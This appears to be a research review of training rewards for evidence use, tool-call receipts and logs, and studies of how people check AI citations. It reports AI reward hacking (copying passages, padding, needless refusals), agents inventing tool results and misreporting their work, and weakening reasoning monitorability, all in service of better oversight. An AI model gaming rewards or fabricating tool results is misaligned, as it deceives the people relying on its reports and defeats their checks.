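The average covers every piece of code the model ran. The weight on the answer, *w*₁, is larger than *w*₂, so a correct answer still counts most. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, classifies each output as useful or not based on the question, the output and basic data such as coordinates.

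If *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 0.5, a right answer with one useful crop scores 1.5. Adding a useless crop lowers the total to 1.25, so averaging discourages needless crops. Under its instructions, the judge also marks down huge crops in which the target is barely visible. A crop doesn't have to show everything, so a model comparing two objects can get the full tool score by cropping only one of them. On tasks that need no visual search, the tool score stays near zero and mainly penalizes misuse, such as invalid coordinates.

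Hou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they applied reinforcement learning to it directly, it soon stopped writing code, because it was right less often when it used code than when it answered without it. So they first trained it to imitate 333,000 recorded examples, then trained it with the new reward for 200 steps.

In the table, the first number is accuracy. The second is the share of all questions that got both a right answer and at least one relevant crop, as judged by GPT-4o.

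| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% / 49.7% | 73.1% / 24.7% | 69.1% / 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% / 34.1% | 70.1% / 20.1% | 68.5% / 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% / 7.0% | 76.8% / 1.0% | 71.2% / 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% / 68.0% | 76.1% / 33.5% | 71.3% / 13.3% |

CodeV had a relevant crop for 80% of its correct answers on V*, against 59% for DeepEyes, so a reviewer can confirm more of CodeV's answers by looking at the crops. But the two models were equally accurate. On HR-Bench 8K, where the images are largest, four fifths of CodeV's correct answers still had no relevant crop. The test also favored CodeV, because GPT-4o checked each crop using almost the same question that the judge had used in training.

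A fairer comparison is with the copy trained for accuracy alone, which started from the same model. The full reward raised average accuracy from 67.5% to 69.7% on perception benchmarks and from 51.2% to 54.2% on reasoning benchmarks. Hou and colleagues don't report how often the accuracy-only copy made relevant crops, so the full reward's effect on relevance is unknown.

The model is rewarded for obtaining a useful crop, whether or not the crop affects its answer. To test whether it does, Hou and colleagues altered every image that the tools returned on V* in four ways: they masked it, replaced it with noise, replaced it with a crop of another place, or removed it. The table shows how often each model's behavior changed, as a range over the four alterations.

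| Model | Written reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 17–40% | 3–18% | 1–4% |
| DeepEyes | 3–6% | 0–0.5% | 5–6% |
| CodeV | 79–90% | 24–51% | 8–10% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tools. The crops clearly affect what it writes and does next, but at least nine in ten of its answers stayed the same when every crop was useless. The model still had the full photograph, and it often switched to another way of answering, such as reasoning in text. The test also doesn't show that the reward made CodeV more responsive to the crops. The imitation stage might have done that, and Hou and colleagues didn't test the model as it was after that stage.

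### Rewarding crops that suffice for the answer

Liu and colleagues compared how much models depend on their crops and on their written reasoning. They took finished runs, changed one of the two, and had the model produce its final answer again. GPT-4o changed the text by inserting one mistake, such as a wrong color, and software replaced the crops with random noise. The table gives the effect on V* accuracy in percentage points. The last row shows a model they trained with a new reward.

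| Model | Mistake in the text | Noise instead of crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −0.5 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | +0.6 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −17.8 | −3.1 |

All three effects of the text are statistically significant, and none of the effects of the crops are. Liu and colleagues infer that the first two models largely ignore their crops. The experiment can't quite show this, because the text stays fixed when the crops change. Suppose a model looks at a crop, writes "the glove is white" and then answers "white". If the crop is replaced with noise, the model can still copy its answer from the sentence. The test would then find that the crop had no effect, even though the model got its answer from the crop. Hou and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it lets the model continue from the altered image.

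To make the crops matter more, Liu and colleagues reward crops that are enough to answer the question without the rest of the picture:

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × *S* × *M*

*S* is 1 if a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gets the right answer from the question and the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. *M* is the average amount of image data in the crops across all attempts at the question, divided by the amount in this attempt, and capped at 2. If three attempts return crops of 100, 200 and 300 units, the average is 200 and the values of *M* are 2, 1 and 0.67. If the smallest crop misses the target, its *S* is 0 and it earns no bonus, while the other two earn 0.5 and 0.33. The reward therefore favors the smallest crop that still contains the answer.

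Liu and colleagues also trained copies of the same starting model with other rewards, which comes close to the matched comparison needed to test the outcome-reward hypothesis. The table includes two forms of support. Crops are "sufficient" if GPT-4o could answer correctly from them alone, and "reliable" if they supported everything in the model's answer. Crop size is the total area of a run's crops relative to the area of the picture.

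| Reward | Sufficient | Reliable | Crop size | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 28.8% | 20.0% | 15% | 1.4 |
| With a bonus for using crops | 7.9% | 3.7% | 8% | 1.0 |
| With *S* and *M* | 75.9% | 61.3% | 4% | 1.0 |
| With *S* only | 58.1% | 25.7% | 199% | 2.0 |

This is good evidence that the reward affects the quality of the crops. The bonus for using crops did worse than no bonus, as one would expect if it encourages empty calls. The last row shows that *M* is needed, because without it the model learned to return almost the whole picture twice.

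It is much less certain that the better crops influenced the answers. When noise replaced its crops, the new model lost 3.1 points, or six questions (*p* = 0.07). On HR-Bench 4K, its accuracy rose by 1.0 point under the same change. Liu and colleagues take the lower *p*-values as a sign of greater reliance on crops, but the experiment's only significant effect of crops was for Pixel-Reasoner, on one part of HR-Bench 8K. They also didn't replace the crops of the copies trained with the other rewards. Their comparison therefore shows that rewards can change whether crops support an answer, but not whether rewards change how much the model uses the crops.

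### Training with the evidence removed

A more direct way to reward dependence on evidence is to hide the evidence and see whether the model still gives the same answer. *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2025; a different team from TIR-Judge's) does this during training. Its model, also based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lists the coordinates of the regions it relies on instead of calling a crop tool, then gives its reasoning and answer.

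The team prepared three versions of each training picture:

- In the original, the model should mark the relevant region and answer correctly.
- With the relevant region masked, it should answer "unknown".
- With irrelevant regions masked, it should answer as usual. This version is a control, because without it the model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever it sees a mask.

Software made the masks for the dataset, which has about 100,000 pictures. A language model listed the things to look for in each question, such as the man and his shirt for "What does his shirt say?", and an object detector located them in the picture.

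The reward has parts for the answer, the format and the regions. On the original and the control picture, a right answer earns 1, and "unknown" costs the model a penalty. The region part is higher when the marked boxes overlap the relevant region and lower when they overlap irrelevant ones. On the picture without the evidence, only the answer and format count, and the answer part has this form:

- "unknown": +*a*
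- a wrong guess: −*b*
- the right answer: −*b* − *c*, where *c* is greater than *b*

If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, "unknown" earns 1, a wrong guess loses 0.5 and the right answer loses 1.5. The right answer loses the most because a model that names the word on a hidden shirt must have got it from somewhere other than the shirt. This reasoning holds only if the masks cover every place the word appears. If the word is also on a poster that the detector missed, the reward penalizes the model for reading visible evidence.

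Xu, Jing and colleagues tested their trained model on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. With that evidence masked, the model abstained on 64.1% of the questions, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes and 46.1% for GRIT, another model trained to mark regions. When the researchers replaced the whole picture with a different one, the rates were 61.4%, 40.3% and 46.3%, respectively. Their model therefore still gave a definite answer to more than a third of the questions without the evidence.

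The comparison also favors DeFacto's model because the team trained it specifically to answer "unknown". DeepEyes may have run under poor conditions. It scored 40.4% in this study on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, while the model it was trained from scored 79.1%.

The team's own training variants are more informative. The team compared the full reward with one that covered only right answers and correct format, using the same training data for the earlier imitation stage. Localization is scored from 0 to 100 and requires both a well-placed box and a right answer.

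| Training | Localization | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with masked pictures | 2.9 | 57.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning for answers and format | 20.9 | 56.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the full reward | 35.5 | 60.8% |

The full reward did best, but it adds both the rules for hidden evidence and the region reward, so the gain can't be credited to either one alone. In the second row, reinforcement learning without any reward for well-placed boxes still greatly improved the boxes, with no change in accuracy. The earlier training on masked pictures may have helped, but this result counts against the outcome-reward hypothesis, since outcome rewards evidently don't always make evidence worse.

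A model could pass the masking test with a wrong citation, because the test hides the evidence that people marked rather than the region the model cited. For example, a model could correctly base its answer on the shirt in the picture, cite the man's shoes, and still abstain once the shirt was hidden. A stricter test would mask only the cited region and check whether the answer changed.

### Rewarding text citations that affect the answer

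Researchers have built rewards for causal faithfulness in text too. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by what happens to the model's own probability of writing a statement when the software removes text from the input:

reward = log *P*(statement, given only the cited sentences) − log *P*(statement, given everything except the cited sentences)

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the text is not. In the zip code example, suppose the judge assigns 89706 a probability of 0.95 given only page 5 and 0.10 given the text without page 5. Citing page 5 earns log 0.95 − log 0.10, or about 2.25. If page 13 also gives the zip code, the judge can answer without page 5, so citing page 5 alone earns 0 and citing both pages earns 2.25. The reward is therefore highest for citing every copy of a fact, although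 a reader needs only one. If the judge can produce the zip code from its training alone, no citation earns much.

Chuang and colleagues started with a model that already cited sentences. For each statement, it proposed ten sets of citations, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these improved citations, using 2,000 documents and no human labels. On a benchmark of long documents, a combined measure of citation recall and precision rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model again chose among several sets.

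Those scores come from GPT-4o's judgment of whether the cited sentences support the statements. The training reward measures influence, but the evaluation measures support, so the results don't directly show that the citations became more causally faithful. The method also leaves the statements unchanged and teaches a model to cite the evidence it used rather than to use better evidence.

*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the answers, by rewarding a model for responses that depend on the evidence. The training questions are labeled with the documents that contain the needed facts. The reward is how much the log-probability of the model's response drops when the most important of these documents is removed, divided by the square root of the response's length. In the version that also checks correctness, a wrong answer earns no reward.

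The researchers trained copies of the same starting models with several rewards. The citation reward checks only whether the response cites the right documents. The table shows accuracy on PRGB, a benchmark that replaces facts with placeholders so that models can't answer from memory.

| Model | Before | Accuracy reward | Citation reward | Dependence reward | Dependence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
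| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 84.7% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 74.1% | 76.6% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 73.8% | 76.7% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 79.3% |

Rewarding dependence worked better than rewarding accuracy in three of the four cases and equally well in the other. The paper reports an advantage of more than 3 points in every comparison, but the advantage over the accuracy reward ranges from 0 to 3.6. Rewarding the right document names helped least. The accuracy reward also made every model better at answering from documents, by 1.4 to 2.9 points, which is further evidence that outcome rewards don't necessarily teach models to ignore evidence. This may be because many of the training questions require combining facts from several documents.

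It isn't always desirable for a model to depend on the documents it is given. Tan and colleagues note that if a document is wrong and the model's memory is right, their method may penalize the model for giving the correct answer. A developer might accept that in a system meant to follow a company's records, but it would be a serious fault in a system meant to check whether those records are right.

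### How models game evidence rewards

Training can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Most of the methods above needed protection against it. Without *M*, Liu and colleagues' model returned whole pictures. Without the division by length, Tan and colleagues' models repeated text until their responses reached the maximum length. Chuang and colleagues found that their method tended to choose longer citations, so a model could learn to lengthen its citations instead of learning where to cite. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations, but the average citation still grew from 84 to 106 tokens during training.

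Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the check on the evidence is crude. Their models received a picture and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. One reward compared the response with a reference answer by counting shared words. Another added points for mentioning things in the picture:

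evidence score = 1.5 × √(listed words mentioned ÷ all listed words)

A large model had written each picture's list in advance, with about 19 entries. If a list has 16 words, a response that mentions four scores 0.75 and one that mentions all 16 scores 1.5. The reward also penalizes words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. Neither part checks whether the words are used sensibly. A response such as "I can't help. The image contains a knife, a table and a lamp" would score well even if the user had asked a harmless question about the lamp.

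A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged how many responses exploited the reward instead of doing the task.

| Model size (parameters) | Outcome reward | Reference answer | Reference answer and picture words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Adding the picture words made hacking more common at every size, though it was still less common than under the outcome reward, which strongly favored refusals. The increases are small, at 2.2 to 3.4 points, or 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions. They also don't show that the models stuffed their responses with listed words, which is Yao and colleagues' explanation, because the judge's criteria mostly concern needless refusals and generic answers, and none covers invented or irrelevant evidence.

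On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list with a model that judged whether the response was grounded in the picture. Adding the evidence score lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that evidence rewards help only when the check is reliable. That is probably right, but this comparison changes the task as well as the check. The model that judged responses during training also measured the hacking afterwards, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

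A reliable check can still reward the wrong behavior. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, rewarding it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. A sentence copied from a passage is almost always supported by it, so the model soon learned to copy.

| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied from passages | Average length in words | Questions declined | Answers with the expected facts |
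|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for changing too much | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Reviewers can check a quotation more easily than a paraphrase, so copying isn't in itself bad for them. The harm here is that the answers became too short to contain what the user needed. Each penalty stopped one shortcut but encouraged another. When Pham and colleagues penalized copying, the model declined most questions, and many of its sentences contained only information already in the question.

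Pham and colleagues propose giving credit to single sentences instead of whole answers. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with the others written for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. The method was tested with four models on five sets of questions. Among sentences the models wrote in their own words, the unsupported share typically fell by 38%, and the answers contained 46% more supported ones. It was the only method tested that avoided all the shortcuts in every case. But a model could still earn credit for a sentence written from memory if it happens to agree with a passage.

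## What the record contains and what it leaves out

The tests and rewards described so far all assume an accurate record of what the tools returned. A model's own account can't serve as that record, because models sometimes report results that no tool produced. *how do you know an llm actually used its tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model without any tools that answered a question about Apple's share price. The model wrote that it needed a tool called get_stock_price and that the tool was available, and gave the price as $193.67. A log from the software that ran the model would have contained no call to get_stock_price.

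### Invented tool results

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents, most of them based on older models, with simulated tools such as a calendar and a weather service. Depending on the model, agents reported a tool's result without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The software running the agents was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model ran no tool, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the request. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling interface.

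People may not notice such inventions when they read the answer. In a sample of 100 runs, at least two of the three annotators accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool. The annotators had a description of each task but not the correct values.

Models also invent results when a tool runs and fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes 2,100 runs in which researchers introduced faults into four agents' tools. Depending on the agent, 6–26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Inventions were most common, at up to 38%, when tools returned partial data. Agents more often admitted failure when they met an outright denial. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) covers correct calls that return nothing usable. Instructions prevented inventions when they gave the model an alternative to answering, such as simply reporting that the value is unavailable.

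Newer models still do this, though perhaps less often. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Upstox, Anthropic acknowledges that the model sometimes falsifies the results of tools that fail. In a related test, models summarized a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic found that the summaries were dishonest in 65.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

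### Signed receipts

The software that runs the tools can fix this by saving their output before the model sees it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) adds a signed receipt for every call. The receipt lists the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output, such as an email's sender, along with hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge one.

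A checking program then compares the answer with the receipts. If the answer cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the model invented the call. If the answer mentions five emails and the receipt lists three, the model misreported the result. In tests on 1,800 scenarios, the program caught 94.2% of invented calls and 87.6% of wrong counts. Basu inserted these errors into correct answers, so the rates may not hold for errors that models make on their own. Gurram tried a simpler check that blocked any answer containing a number that wasn't in the tools' output, but it sometimes flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented values.

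Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate a receipt's signature, but the published formula for the signature includes neither that number nor the key facts. A hash can confirm that a saved page is unaltered, but if nobody saved the page, the reviewer can't recover its text from the hash.

A citation and a log can both be genuine but not belong together, for example if software attaches Monday's quote to Tuesday's answer. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from OpenReward's) combines the claim, the exact quote, the source's version and the ordered list of tool calls into one hash. The team's checker caught 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate swaps. When the team attached records to the wrong claims, the full method caught 99% of the swaps, while linking the citation and log only by a shared run number caught 23%.

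An intact record can still contain bad evidence. Hu and colleagues' checker rejected all 144 records that they had damaged, for example by altering a quote. But a simple test of whether a quote supports a claim, which requires only that half of the claim's words appear in the quote, accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. The researchers therefore keep the two checks separate. Their method also assumes that the recording software writes down what actually happened, since a hash protects whatever the software wrote, even if it is false.

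### What a reviewer needs to repeat a check

A reviewer should be able to repeat a check without asking the model anything. The table lists what the reviewer needs to do this for the quote in the zip code example and for a tumor measurement of 21 mm.

| What to save | Quote: "89706" | Measurement: 21 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The PDF, its version and the date the system obtained it | The original scan, its date, image series and pixel size |
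| Request | The search phrase, the search settings and all five returned pages | The outlining tool's version and settings, and the region the model selected |
| Location | The whole of page 5, with the quote marked | The slice and the crop's coordinates on it |
| Processing | The combined, shrunken image of the pages that the model received | The mask, and the code that measures it |

To check the quote, the reviewer opens the saved page 5, finds the zip code, and reads the lines around it to see which office it belongs to. The other four pages might show a different zip code for the same office. The reviewer needs the saved version because the source may change. If the office has moved, a correct reading of the old document will look like a mistake to a reviewer who opens only the current one.

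To check the measurement, the reviewer reruns the code on the saved mask and should get 21 mm again. If the record contained only a crop enlarged three times, the tumor would span three times as many pixels, and the reviewer might calculate 63 mm. Rerunning the code checks only the arithmetic, so the reviewer also has to look at the mask on the original slice to check the tumor's boundary.

Some tool calls can't be repeated later to check what they returned. Gurram reran 10,396 saved calls to simulators whose output depended only on their inputs, and got the original output every time, apart from the dates in some forecasts. The test left out the calendar because other sessions kept changing it. Live web search results can also change, so a reviewer needs the saved results as well as the search phrase.

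The record also has to include the inputs that the tool actually used. In another of Gurram's experiments, software changed one detail of a model's first request, such as London to Manchester, before the tool ran. An answer with Manchester's weather looks correct to anyone who can't see which city the tool looked up. When the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, but a panel of three judge models, which had only descriptions of the tasks, found an increase of only 9.6 points.

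Long outputs create a similar problem, because the model may receive only part of what the tool produced. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents with a chemistry simulator whose reports run to 846,800 characters. Software either cut the report to a fixed length and pasted it into the model's input, or saved it as a file that the model could read in parts. The researchers reran all 11,007 simulator calls and found that agents that read the file through an outline had computed the correct value about as often as the others, but gave it as their answer less often. A log of the full reports would therefore contain correct values that a model may never have read, so it should also save the text that reached the model.

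### What a valid citation can hide

With a full record, a reviewer can look for contrary evidence that the model retrieved but didn't cite. Basu's program helps by listing tool calls that the answer never mentions. But it doesn't check the individual pages a call returns, so if one search returns five pages and the model cites only page 5, the program won't flag a contradiction on page 13. The reviewer has to read the uncited pages or have another program compare them with the claim.

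Models can also miss or disregard contradictions in their input. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) kept each of 40 questions fixed while adding, removing or contradicting the evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash still answered in 5% of the cases with an inserted contradiction, only a few answers in a test this small. Citation support scores may not reveal this fault, since the cited passage may fully support the claim.

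A record can also be accurate when the source is unreliable. If a system cites the third-party page with the doubtful Las Vegas zip code, the saved page, date and quote will all match the citation. The reviewer needs to know who published the page and when, and whether the system looked for an official source.

A log has no entry for a search the system never made, so a reviewer can notice the gap only by knowing where the system should have looked. This matters most for claims that something is absent. Basu's program accepts such a claim if the cited search returned nothing, but a search can also return nothing because the phrase was misspelled or the database was the wrong one. Good evidence of absence includes the places searched, the phrases used, and some reason to think the search would have found the item if it existed.

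### GroundEval

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, turns this idea into a test with no judge model. GroundEval scores an agent's final answer and its trajectory, the sequence of searches it made and documents it opened. Software first records an agent at work and drafts rules about which places it must check and which documents it may use. A person corrects the draft, and a program then scores later runs against it. The test has three tracks:

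- Silence asks whether something happened, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. Before answering "no", the agent must check the places where the report could be.
- Perspective asks what a particular person could have known on a certain date. The agent may use only documents that existed by then and that the person had permission to open.
- Counterfactual asks whether one event would have happened without another. The agent must find records that link the two, and closeness in time isn't enough.

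The combined score is:

score = (*a* × answer score + *t* × trajectory score) × (1 − *v*)²

The weights *a* and *t* are 0.3 and 0.7 for Silence, 0.4 and 0.6 for Perspective, and 0.5 each for Counterfactual. The violation rate, *v*, rises when the agent opens forbidden documents. If *v* is 0.5, the agent keeps a quarter of its score.

In one Silence case, the agent was asked whether a certain web page had been created on 2 March. It answered that no such page existed, and cited a meeting and another page. The page was in one of 11 places on the list, but the agent never opened it. The agent's answer score was 0, its trajectory score was 0.273 and it had no violations, so its combined score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two judge models that saw only the question and the agent's response scored the response 0.9 and 0.85. One credited the agent with checking all activity on that date.

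Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and 22,530 logged events.

| Track | Answer score, no tools | Answer score, with tools | Trajectory score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 | 0.403 |
| Perspective | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 | 0.359 |
| Counterfactual | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 | 0.210 |

Tools lowered the answer scores on two of the three tracks, so access to records doesn't guarantee better answers. A shallow search may have made the model more confident in a wrong "no", as in the case of the missing page, but the average scores aren't enough to confirm this.

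Flynt's main argument is that a right answer can rest on invalid evidence, which a check of the answer alone would miss. That is true in principle, but the agent's answer was wrong in all three of the paper's detailed cases, so comparing it with the correct answer would have exposed each failure. The judge models had neither the correct answer nor the log. The high scores they gave are good evidence that a judge needs such records, but not that a judge who had them would still fail.

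In the detailed Perspective case, the published combined score also seems to omit the penalty for violations. The agent broke access rules seven times, yet its combined score of 0.230 is simply 0.6 times its trajectory score of 0.384.

The harder problem in real use is writing the list of places to check. The designer of a simulated company knows where every document is, but in other settings GroundEval's draft rules include only what the first agent accessed. If that agent never opened the incident archive, the archive won't be on the list unless the human reviewer adds it. The log also omits any evidence that a developer put directly into the model's instructions.

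### Logs and unwritten reasoning

Logs of tool use may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better base models to better reasoning without written steps. Some kinds of training can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

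A tool log doesn't depend on the model's willingness or ability to describe its reasoning. If a model never opened page 5 of a document, the log will show that, however convincing the model's explanation is. But a model that can work out more on its own may call fewer tools, which would leave less to inspect. The log also doesn't record what happens between the last tool result and the answer, such as how much weight the model gave to each passage.

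Even a complete log records only what the model received, so a reader cannot tell from it which evidence the model relied on. The log does make it easier to test whether a particular passage influenced the answer. A researcher who alters the passage and reruns the model needs the exact original input to tell whether a different answer came from that change or from some other difference between the runs.

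## How people use evidence when they review a model's judgment

A complete record of evidence helps only if someone reads it and acts on what it shows. Researchers measure how reliable people think an answer is (trust), whether they look at the evidence (checking), and whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones (accuracy). One of these can rise while another falls. A citation can raise trust even if nobody opens it, and a reviewer who does open it can still miss an error in the answer.

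*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who take advice from chatbots and similar systems. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI's answer, but few directly measured whether people doubted or checked it. If people accept fewer wrong answers after a design change, it is therefore often unclear whether they checked more or just became more suspicious of everything.

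### Citations as trust cues

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated the answers on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Some answers had reference links, and some of those links were invalid, for example because they were invented or broken. Links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer, and it made no difference whether they were valid.

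The answers didn't change with the links, so the experiment shows that people trust references they haven't verified, not that bad links made them believe false answers. The effect on trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions. Links encouraged some inspection, since people who had them clicked more and spent longer on the results. But across the AI conditions, greater trust in the answers was associated with less time spent on them.

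In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025), 303 participants each asked a chatbot roughly ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, and others got random ones, which the software had found for other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

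Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. "Checking" meant hovering over a citation to see its web address, so this figure may overstate how often people read a source. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing the address may have removed the undeserved trust, but people who were already skeptical may also have been more likely to check.

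Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that source icons and confidence statements have little lasting effect on trust in a chatbot's answer. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The screenshots had source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both, or neither. Source icons produced slightly more trust than a confidence percentage, by 0.16 standard deviations, but not reliably more than no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, and participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones by 1.9 standard deviations.

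Before they learned this, participants rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at 3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5. One of the wrong answers gave a maximum daily dose about three times that in the right answer. Participants couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing source icons, not of checking the sources.

### Who opens the evidence

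People seem to check AI answers less than they say they do. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users of AI chatbots, and about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who counted clicks on links to outside sources found rates between 10% and 28%.

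That study put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or "do more research". One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. A control group saw only the verdict and certainty restated in words.

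| Group | Participants | Opened all the evidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69 | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 69 | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 70 | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants probably checked the evidence this often both because it was one click away and because they knew their job was to evaluate the system. In early trials, they read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI, so the team added the time limit and changed the question to draw attention back to the verdict.

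Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, by about 0.6 standard deviations, but didn't reliably change how often they used wrong verdicts. The paper concludes that explanations need not cause overreliance (accepting a model's output when it is wrong) if people can also see the evidence. The data fit this conclusion, but every group had the evidence, so the study can't show that the evidence prevented overreliance. Participants also chose "do more research" for 27% of the right verdicts, so choosing it doesn't necessarily mean they had found an error.

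People who used the evidence more tended to trust the system less (a correlation of −0.29), while people who used the explanations more tended to trust it more (0.26). The paper also reports that trust and acceptance were positively correlated across all participants (0.43) but negatively correlated within each of the three groups. These two results are unlikely to both be right, because the groups hardly differed in trust or acceptance.

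Many participants complained that the names of the sources had been removed. Some looked for other signs of quality and treated statistics as a mark of a respectable source. Reviewers who can't see who published a passage may therefore judge it by its style.

Expressions of uncertainty may also prompt people to check citations. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure" to answers raised the rate of citation checks from 30% to 70%, but only six people took part.

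### Full documents, passages and explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe*, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), measures more clearly how well people catch errors. A language model had extracted 15 answers from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some with plausible wrong answers, so about 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong. They divided 162 members of the public into three equal groups. One group could open the full article, one saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and one read an explanation that a language model had written.

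| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two rows about rejected answers are estimates calculated from the rows above them. Accepting a right answer adds equally to accuracy and to acceptance, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers. If *c* is the share of wrong answers that people reject, then:

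accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × *c* − 0.3 × (1 − *c*)

For the group with explanations, the left side is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives a *c* of about 0.41.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people with explanations missed about three in five wrong answers, while people with passages missed about one in five, which is the most important result for an overseer. The explanation group still did well overall because most answers were right and it accepted nearly all of those. The passages saved time compared with the full article without reducing the share of errors people caught, but people who had them also rejected more right answers.

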